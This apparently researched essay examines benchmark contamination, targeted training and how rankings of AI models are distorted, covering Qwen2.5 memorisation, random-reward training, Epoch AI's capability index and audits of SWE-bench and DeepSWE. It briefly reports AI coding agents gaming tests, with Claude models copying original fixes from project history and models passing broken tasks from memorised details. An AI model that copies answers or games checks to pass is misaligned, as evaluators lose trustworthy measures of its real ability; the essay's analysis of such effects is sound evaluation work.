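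*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. In one version, every answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward. In another, attempts earned a reward if they matched the model's most common wrong answer. Both versions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from a different developer, gained little or got worse.

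Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at maths that almost any training helps it, or its pretraining data might have included the test, and it is recalling the answers. They looked for memorised questions by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it completed the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
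| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a US school contest | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could complete many of the older problems and none of the newer ones. After seeing only 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. Skill at maths can't explain this, because a truncated question often doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

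The team then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions at random, so Qwen could not have seen them in training. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage caused the gains from random rewards. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Qwen memorised parts of the older tests, which is very strong. Random arithmetic is newer than MATH-500, but it also tests a different skill. Choosing a good method helps on MATH-500 problems, while a long sum mainly requires careful working. New contest problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a closer comparison.

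Two other causes probably contributed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when its prompt used the standard chat format, which was not in its pretraining data, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only made up for this drop. Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised the share of answers in which Qwen reasoned in computer code from 65% to over 90%, and that its code-based answers were more often right. They explain that the training software limits the size of each update in a way that can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, even when the rewards are meaningless.

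Whatever the mix of causes, a rise in Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score is poor evidence that a training method teaches mathematics. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on benchmarks that have not leaked and on models from several families.

### A hard case: 100,000 new olympiad problems

Suppose a developer commissions 100,000 new olympiad-style problems and trains a model on them. None of the problems comes from the benchmark, and a search for copied text finds no matches.

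Some of the problems could still give away test answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a check in which an AI judge reads one training sample and one benchmark question and decides whether the sample would give an unfair advantage. The judge's instructions define "answer leakage" as a case where solving the training problem gives the answer to the benchmark question, for example because the benchmark question is a special case of the training problem.

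One MATH-500 problem shows where the boundary lies. It asks for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. That is true whenever n divides 24. Since 24 has eight divisors and the question excludes 1, the answer is 7. A developer's new problems might include any of these:

| New training problem | Answer | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The same question about 2ᵏ, for any k | The number of divisors of k, minus 1 | The test answer, after setting k to 24 |
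| The same question about 2³⁶ | 8 | The method but not the answer |
| How many perfect squares divide 2²⁴ × 3¹⁰? | 78 | Practice with related ideas |

The problem about 2ᵏ counts as answer leakage under the Nemotron definition, even though it may share few words with the test question. The problem about perfect squares is ordinary practice. The problem about 2³⁶ is harder to classify, and a set of 100,000 problems would probably contain many like it.

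*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways that test material can influence training, describes "distributional" contamination, in which the test items are new but their pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning the test was meant to require. The paper treats this as a fault in what the test measures, which cleaning the data would not fix.

A model that trains on past olympiad problems and then solves new ones has a real skill. Human contestants prepare the same way, working through past problems until they recognise the types. If the developer only wants a model that is good at olympiad problems, "contamination" is too strong a word for this training.

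A developer can find out what kind of skill a model has gained by testing it on a contest written after training, then on proofs, and then on physics or programming. If the model has improved only on the new contest, the skill is narrow.

### Skills that depend on a familiar task

Researchers can also look for narrow skill by slightly changing a familiar task. *MaxxBench* (Lo and Lo, 2026) does this with 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects involved, which makes leakage less likely. Lo and Lo changed each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. Many agents did much worse on the altered tasks.

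Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The drops suggest that the models had learned habits suited to the original tasks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, because they add a requirement that a model can fail to meet. If each model met the new requirement about four times in five and otherwise did as well as before, its score would fall by roughly the amount observed. The same would be true of a model with no targeted training.

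A fairer test would measure the added difficulty separately. Researchers could time human programmers on both versions, or make some changes that simplify the task. They could also compare how much each model's score drops, since a model with more targeted training should drop more. Here the two drops differ by only 2.5 points, too little to mean much with 89 tasks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared models trained on a benchmark's training portion with models trained directly on its test portion. They called the difference in test scores the Oracle Performance Gap. If training on the training portion raised a score from 50% to 78% and training on the test portion raised it to 80%, the gap would be 2 points.

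The actual gaps were small. Models trained on the training portion did nearly as well as models trained on the test portion, so a developer can get almost the full benefit of training on the test without touching it. Doing well on unseen questions usually means that a model has learned something useful, and that is true here within the benchmark. But despite their high benchmark scores, the models struggled when Chen and colleagues gave them stress tests with unfamiliar kinds of problem, different levels of difficulty, and counterfactual scenarios, which change an assumption the model would normally rely on. The training and test portions are evidently so similar that doing well on the test portion after practising on the training portion is weak evidence of wider ability.

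The gap might also be small because reinforcement learning on the test portion is a slow way to memorise it. The training signal shows only whether the model's answer earned a reward, not what the correct answer is. Training the model to imitate written answers might produce a larger gap.

Narrow skill can take the form of a shortcut. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), Alam and Rastogi trained models on two problems for which a computer can find the best answer. One was activity scheduling, where the model has to fit as many activities as possible into a timetable without overlaps. Repeatedly choosing the activity that finishes earliest among those that still fit always works. Alam and Rastogi used only timetables with a single best solution, so they could check which activities the model chose as well as how many. Training raised the scores, but often by strengthening superficial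 rules of thumb rather than teaching the models a new way of reasoning. A model with such habits may do well on timetables like those it practised on and fail when the pattern changes.

Familiarity can matter even on a benchmark meant to test unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI puzzles, a model has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. The testing software represents each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported this in its analysis of the 2025 ARC Prize results and concluded that the model's training data had included a lot of ARC material.

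Here the model recalls the format of the puzzles rather than their answers. It could have learned the format without Google doing anything improper, because ARC has public puzzles that developers may train on and many web pages explain the colour code. The hidden puzzles can still be new to the model. But a model that recognises the type of puzzle can use what it has learned about the usual transformations, so its score is a less direct measure of how it handles something unfamiliar.

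### How far training transfers

A general gain transfers to other tasks more than a narrow one does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this transfer in more than 20 open models whose developers had trained them further for reasoning. The tests covered maths, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at maths failed to transfer those gains to other fields.

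The team calculated a "transferability index", which is the gain on other tasks divided by the gain on maths, with both gains measured as percentages of the original model's score. If a model's maths score rose by 50% and its planning score by 10%, the index for planning would be 20%. A negative index means that training for maths made the model worse at the other tasks.

The models in that survey differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on maths alone, some by imitating written solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost abilities. Imitation changed the models' internal workings and choice of words much more, which may be why it did more damage.

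This result makes it hard to say in general whether maths training transfers to other tasks. A small model that learned maths by imitating a larger one may be much less capable at other tasks than you would expect from its maths score. Two models with the same maths score could differ widely in general ability because their developers used different training methods.

The field a model trains in also matters. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares training on single fields with training on a mixture. It introduces Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields.

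| Field tested | Gain from training in other fields |
|---|---|
| Maths | Yes |
| Programming | Yes |
| Science | Yes |
| Logic puzzles | Little without practice in the same field |
| Simulation, such as predicting a program's output | Little without practice in the same field |
| Questions about tables | Little without practice in the same field |

The Guru team attribute the difference to pretraining. Web text contains a lot of maths, code and science, so a model already has skills in those fields that almost any reasoning practice can bring out. It has seen much less of the other three, so it has to learn them directly. If that is right, transfer will mainly raise scores in the fields that are already popular as benchmarks, because only those fields gain from training on other fields.

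Leakage may explain some of these gains. The Guru team started from Qwen2.5 models, which had memorised parts of several maths tests. If random rewards can raise such a model's score on MATH-500, then practice at programming might raise it too, without any transfer of reasoning. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 5,000 logic puzzles and reported better results on AIME and AMC problems. The same doubt applies here, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had memorised problems from both contests. A gain on the 2025 AIME would be more convincing, because the models could not complete its questions when given the first 60% of the text.

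### Small open models and frontier models

Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning result supports wide transfer, as do the gains in maths, programming and science in the Guru study. If transfer is wide, a developer who trains heavily for one benchmark improves the model at nearly everything, and the benchmark remains a fair guide. The survey of 20 models, the other three fields in the Guru study, and the stress tests by Chen and colleagues support narrow transfer. So does DeepSeek-R1, which improved much more at contest programming than at repairing software.

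The amount of distortion depends on which side is closer to the truth. Suppose that targeted training raises a model's maths score by 20 points. Someone who treats that gain as a measure of general progress overestimates the progress by 4 points if the model's other abilities rise by 16, and by 18 points if they rise by only 2.

Many small open models were trained to imitate larger ones, the method that transferred worst, and several popular base models have memorised benchmark items. A high contest score from such a model is therefore weak evidence of its other abilities, which need to be tested separately. Researchers who compare training methods on these models also need benchmarks newer than the models' training data. Giving every model the same practice before the test, a proposed way to correct scores, would reduce differences in preparation but can't remove answers that a model has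 already memorised.

These findings may not apply to frontier models. Nearly all the controlled experiments trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one or a few fields. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to kv.by. Larger models have usually learned more in pretraining, so if the Guru team's explanation is correct, they should have more skills that practice in another field can bring out. Huan and colleagues' comparison also suggests that frontier models should transfer skills better, because their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

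Frontier developers also train on many fields at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to see transfer between them. Besides its rise on Terminal-Bench, K3.1 Pro gained 312 points over K3 on GDPval-AA, which rates how well models do professional work. Its developer, Moonshot, also reports that the model invents facts less often. These improvements could be transfer from training on programming, or Moonshot could have trained the model for each kind of task separately. Wide transfer should also make the model good at tasks that no developer has trained for, while separate training may not.

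A developer could separate them only by leaving one field out of training and measuring how much the model improved at it anyway. Moonshot did something close to this for safety reasons. It removed the cybersecurity material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks for the version of K3.1 Pro whose parameters it planned to publish. It then tested the models on recently discovered security flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel.

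| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without cybersecurity material | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro with cybersecurity material | 90.5% |

The version without the cybersecurity material still made 48 of the 57 points of progress since K3, so most of this very large model's gain in cybersecurity appears to have come from training in other fields. This is better evidence of transfer between neighbouring fields than between distant ones, because finding a security flaw is a lot like finding an ordinary bug, and K3.1 Pro had plenty of practice with code. Moonshot ran the test itself, and all three percentages match what a test of only 21 problems would give. If the test was that small, the cybersecurity material made a difference of just two problems.

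## Comparing models with each other

Training for one kind of task transfers only partly to others, so a benchmark score depends on both a model's general ability and its gains from training for that kind of task. When developers train for different kinds of tasks, the ranking of their models can depend on which benchmarks someone uses.

A simple formula shows how this happens. It uses log-odds, which express a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 27% chance has log-odds of −1. For each model on each benchmark:

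log-odds of success = ability + targeting − difficulty

A model's ability is the same on every benchmark, and a benchmark's difficulty is the same for every model. Targeting is the extra performance a model gained on one benchmark from training on similar tasks.

Suppose every benchmark has a difficulty of zero. Model A has an ability of 0.5 and no targeting. Model B has an ability of 0, but its developer trained it heavily on maths, which gives it a targeting term of 1.0 on maths benchmarks.

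| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths score | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Office work score | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| Average of one maths and one office benchmark | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| Average of two maths benchmarks and one office benchmark | 62.2% | 65.4% |

A leads in the first average and B in the second, although neither model has changed. B leads whenever maths makes up more than 53% of the benchmarks, so whoever chooses the benchmarks can decide the ranking. B is still the better choice for maths, but picking it for office work because of its higher average would be a mistake.

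Targeting changes scores most in the middle of the range. A targeting term of 1.0 adds 23 points for a model that would otherwise score 50%, but only 3 points for one that would score 95%.

Researchers can't separate ability from targeting from scores alone. A model with an ability of 1.0 and no targeting would also score 73% on maths. B's office score doesn't rule this out, because B could have an ability of 1.0 and be unusually bad at office work. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know how the models were trained or change their training.

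### Giving 56 models the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) obtained the founding result on this problem by changing the models' training. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on the test items. This includes mild forms, such as adding questions and answers to the pretraining text or choosing that text by how well trial models score on benchmarks.

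Researchers tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two of the most influential benchmarks of the time: MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it, because developers' technical reports began to mention training models for benchmark tasks around then.

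Newer models might score higher just because their developers used more computing power. The team estimated each model's pretraining computation, C, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and then fitted this equation:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the score from random guessing, c is the point below which models do no better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises above c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average gap between newer and older models that used the same amount of computation.

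Next, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training portions of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The version of the paper they published at a conference in 2025 gives the size of each gap.

| Benchmark | Gap before the shared training | Gap after it |
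|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the shared training than newer ones, as you would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

The team also created such a gap on purpose by giving the task training to copies of the older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups received further training, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

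Leaked test items could also have produced the original gap, so the team looked at two more benchmarks, the ARC Challenge of school science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual software for these measures the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Tested this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points.

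Memorised answers should help in either format, so most of the advantage probably came from practice at multiple choice. On MMLU, the gap nearly disappeared when the team stopped listing the options, which suggests that the newer models didn't know much more than the older ones.

The shared training also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Before the training, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had about the same accuracy for the same amount of computation. Pythia's low scores had reflected unfamiliarity with the tasks, which hid the advantage of larger Pythia models over smaller ones.

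It is less certain why the newer models were ahead in the first place. Scores still rose with computation after the shared training, so that training hadn't pushed every model to the maximum. But it could have erased a real advantage. If the newer models had learned maths from better textbooks, for example, 600,000 practice problems might still have let the older models catch up. The experiment does show that a fairly small amount of practice could close the gap, which makes the original ranking a poor guide for anyone who plans to train a model further.

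The team found similar results in 36 chat and instruction-following models and on five other benchmarks. Later work supports the general point but gives leakage a larger role for some models. Chen and colleagues found that training on a benchmark's practice portion raises scores almost as much as training on the test itself. However, Qin and colleagues found that one base model could reproduce 80% of GSM8K's test items, and giving every model the same practice can't remove those items from its memory. Two of the team's three members have since helped develop the shared training into a general method called train-before-test.

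The study also predates the large-scale use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In 2024, a few hundred thousand examples were enough to make comparisons between base models fair. But a frontier model may have made millions of practice attempts in environments its developer keeps private. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary task data could be hard to correct for.

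### How an index fits one ability per model

Many people rely on an index that combines benchmarks, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of general capability, even if they never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

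The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The software adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has an ability of 150.

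This equation has no targeting term, so the effect of any targeting has to appear in its other terms. If the difficulties stay at 0 and the slopes at 1, model B's best-fitting ability is 0.47 with one maths and one office benchmark and 0.64 with two maths benchmarks, although its true ability is 0. Model A's fitted ability is 0.5 in both cases, so B overtakes A in the index with two maths benchmarks, as it did in the simple average.

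In practice the software also estimates the benchmarks' difficulties, and targeting affects those estimates too. Suppose A and B are the only models, with one benchmark of each kind. Fitting their log-odds gives both models an ability of 0.5 and rates maths as 0.5 easier than office work. A then does worse than predicted on maths and better than predicted on office work, so it looks specialised in office work, though its developer never trained it for anything in particular. The index goes wrong when developers target a benchmark to different degrees. If both developers had trained for maths equally, the software would only have rated maths as an easier benchmark, and the gap in ability between the models would have been correct.

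Missing scores can add to the error. If B had results only on maths benchmarks of zero difficulty, its fitted ability would be 1.0. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks for each model, and it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to the scores that developers choose to report. It acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate their models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings. This may also cause error, because a model tested in many settings has more chances of a lucky result.

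These errors matter most among the leading models, because they are close together. Ho and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a lead of 0.2 is the difference between scoring 50% and 55%. Fairly modest targeting could reverse that lead, but would be much less likely to reverse GPT-5's lead of about 1.0 over the original GPT-4.

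The predictions fit well overall, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

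### The "Claudiness" dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across all the benchmarks at once. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of the remaining variation.

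The first component captured about half the variation. Every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI treats this component as general capability. In the second component, some of the main weights were positive and others were negative.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office jobs in a simulated company | +0.42 |
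| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level maths problems | −0.26 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The positive weights all belong to tasks in which a model operates something over many steps, whereas a model can answer the other three kinds of question directly. So the main difference between the two companies' models, apart from general capability, corresponded to one of the properties that affect how easy a task is to train on. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on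 purpose, because the pattern matches the company's known priorities.

A model's position on this component is relative to its general capability. The Claude models could do maths, but not as well as would be expected of models that capable. The evidence is fairly weak, since the second component was only slightly larger than one that random data would produce. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with scores from the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they were. The newest models in its two lists date from 2025, and both companies' priorities may have changed since.

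Epoch AI also asks why a single dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, though, a high index score would mostly reflect developers' targeted work on many tasks, and it would be a poor guide to performance on a task that no developer had trained for. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related objection, that the index measures a model's propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which isn't the same as capability.

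Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments as stronger evidence. It proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, though, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

### Whether many benchmarks average out targeting

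The best argument for combining benchmarks into one index is that no developer can target all of them. If one model gets an unfair advantage on some benchmarks and its rival gets one on others, the advantages should roughly cancel.

Suppose a model's targeting varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 1. If training for one benchmark doesn't help on any other, the error in the model's average over n benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If targeting on any two benchmarks has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

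| Number of benchmarks | Error if targeting is unrelated | Error if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 39 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Epoch AI's index combined 39 benchmarks at the time of the Claudiness analysis. If targeting were unrelated across benchmarks, combining 39 of them would reduce the error to about a third of model A's true lead of 0.5 over model B. If targeting had a correlation of 0.5 across benchmarks, the error would be larger than the lead, and adding more benchmarks could not bring it below 0.71.

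Models' scores on different benchmarks will be highly correlated when most of the benchmarks share the properties that make them easy to train on. A developer with a large set of maths problems and known answers can raise its scores on every benchmark that asks for a checkable maths answer. If an index already includes four such benchmarks, adding a fifth mostly counts the effect of the same training again.

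The way people choose benchmarks makes this more likely. Epoch AI's index accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena that rate models by comparing them with each other. The benchmarks weighted most heavily in its general capability component include graduate science questions, contest maths, programming exercises and SWE-bench Verified. A program can grade all of these, and most need only text.

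Epoch AI's own data give the defence some support. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If targeting dominated the scores, benchmarks in different categories would probably agree less.

But many of these comparisons include models released years apart, and Epoch AI warns that such models differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Two benchmarks can both rank a 2025 model above a 2023 model and still rank the best 2025 models differently, and buyers usually want to know how those models compare. Correlations would also be high if the leading developers all trained for every category.

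### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, take their tasks from past changes to real software projects and grade them with automatic tests. OpenAI audited both in 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that the o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. Both faults can make a correct repair fail, unlike weak tests, which accept faulty repairs.

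In one task, the model has to make a program read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears in the original programmer's repair but not in the instructions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

Some tasks have tests that require a specific name the instructions don't give. This fault doesn't affect every model equally, because a model trained on the original fix may be able to supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was in the software's release notes but not in the instructions, and GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its reasoning.

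OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The order of the leading models therefore depended partly on which ones could pass faulty tasks, by guessing or from memory. OpenAI doesn't say how much each model gained this way, so its audit casts doubt on the old ranking but can't correct it.

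OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and that software engineers found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review.

A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the agents' count, or 14.4% by the engineers'. Tests that accept incomplete work could explain some of these passes, but the engineers chose that as the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks. To pass the rest, the model must have guessed or known what the tests required.

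OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, because its own models compete in these rankings. But it had created SWE-bench Verified and publicly recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits went against its earlier positions.

### The wider spread on DeepSWE

DeepSWE, the benchmark whose tasks MaxxBench alters to look for targeted training, avoids some of these problems. Its maker, Datacurve, had programmers write 113 tasks for 91 open-source projects. When DeepSWE came out in May 2026, no model could have seen the answers in a project's public history.

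Differences between models looked much larger on the new tasks. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that models that scored within 30 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro spanned 70 points on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to 0%.

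Practice and leakage may have raised the weaker models' scores on the older benchmark, and DeepSWE may have revealed their weakness. VentureBeat suggests something like this for Haiku. But the two benchmarks differ in so many other ways that the scores aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Past changes to software projects | Written for the benchmark |
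| Average code added by the reference solution | 120 lines | 668 lines |
| Average length of instructions | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Original solution available in the project history | Yes | No |
| Instructions about tests | Tell the model not to change them | None |
| Wrong solutions accepted, according to an AI judge | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct solutions rejected, according to an AI judge | 24% | 1.1% |

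DeepSWE's greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. In the formula at the start of this section, a harder benchmark lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. If that drop were large enough to take Haiku from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to under 0.5% on DeepSWE, then GPT-5.5, which scored 70% on DeepSWE, should have scored over 99% on SWE-bench Pro. It actually scored within 30 points of Haiku there.

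Task length could explain much more. Suppose one model gets each part of a program right 90% of the time and another 70%. On a task with one part, they differ by 20 points. On a task with five parts, all of which have to work, they score 59% and 17%, a difference of 42 points. DeepSWE's solutions are more than five times as long as SWE-bench Pro's, so its scores would spread out more even if no developer had targeted either benchmark. This wider spread corresponds to a steeper slope in Ho and colleagues' equation.

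The test conditions also favoured different models. On SWE-bench Pro, the original solution was still in the project's history, and the Claude models sometimes copied it. Datacurve reviewed about 90 attempts per model and attributed about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's to copying. It found no cases among the GPT models it reviewed. DeepSWE removed that opportunity, so Claude could fall relative to GPT even if the companies had trained their models in the same way.

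The instructions made a difference too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in over 80% of attempts on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18%, respectively, on SWE-bench Pro, where the instructions discouraged it.

The harness is another possible cause. DeepSWE runs every model in the same simple harness, where all edits go through the command line instead of the editing tools each company trained its models to use. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk by a Datacurve engineer, reports that models did about as well in this harness as in their own, but the comparison covered only ten tasks, all from SWE-bench Pro. According to the written account of the talk, the rates at which the AI judge disagreed with the verifiers also aren't true error rates.

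Chance matters less, but it makes small differences between models unreliable. With 113 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of up to 4.7 points. GPT-5.4's two-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better model, while GPT-5.5's 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to chance.

A good statistical fit doesn't rule out targeting either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page estimates an ability for each entrant and a difficulty for each task from 36,289 individual results. Given one success and one failure that weren't used in the fit, the estimates gave the success the higher predicted chance of passing about 84% of the time. But training a model for DeepSWE would improve its results on most of the 113 tasks at once, and the fit would count that improvement as ability.

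Datacurve has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells training data for coding. Shi describes DeepSWE as part of an effort to show that the company's data improves models, and poor scores by most models help Datacurve make the case for buying more. A laboratory that bought similar tasks from Datacurve could also gain an advantage on the benchmark, though there is no evidence that one has. Datacurve has published the tasks and the models' attempts, so anyone can inspect them. Independent replications are harder to find, and the DeepSWE scores that Epoch AI displays come from Datacurve's own leaderboard.

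DeepSWE has become influential. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices. In an equally weighted average of ten benchmarks, that change alone would lower Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about 4 points, but would not change the score of a model that got 70% on both.

Publishing the tasks also ended DeepSWE's main advantage. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) made the tasks and their verifiers downloadable on 30 May 2026, so developers can now train on them or on close imitations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 24% when the benchmark came out, and its later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% in the test by Qin and colleagues. Some of that rise may come from targeting or leakage, which could hardly have affected the launch scores in May 2026.

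## Comparing progress across kinds of task

Targeted training can also distort comparisons over time. If developers increase their training for one field every year, models will seem to advance faster there than in a neglected field, even if general ability rises at a steady rate.

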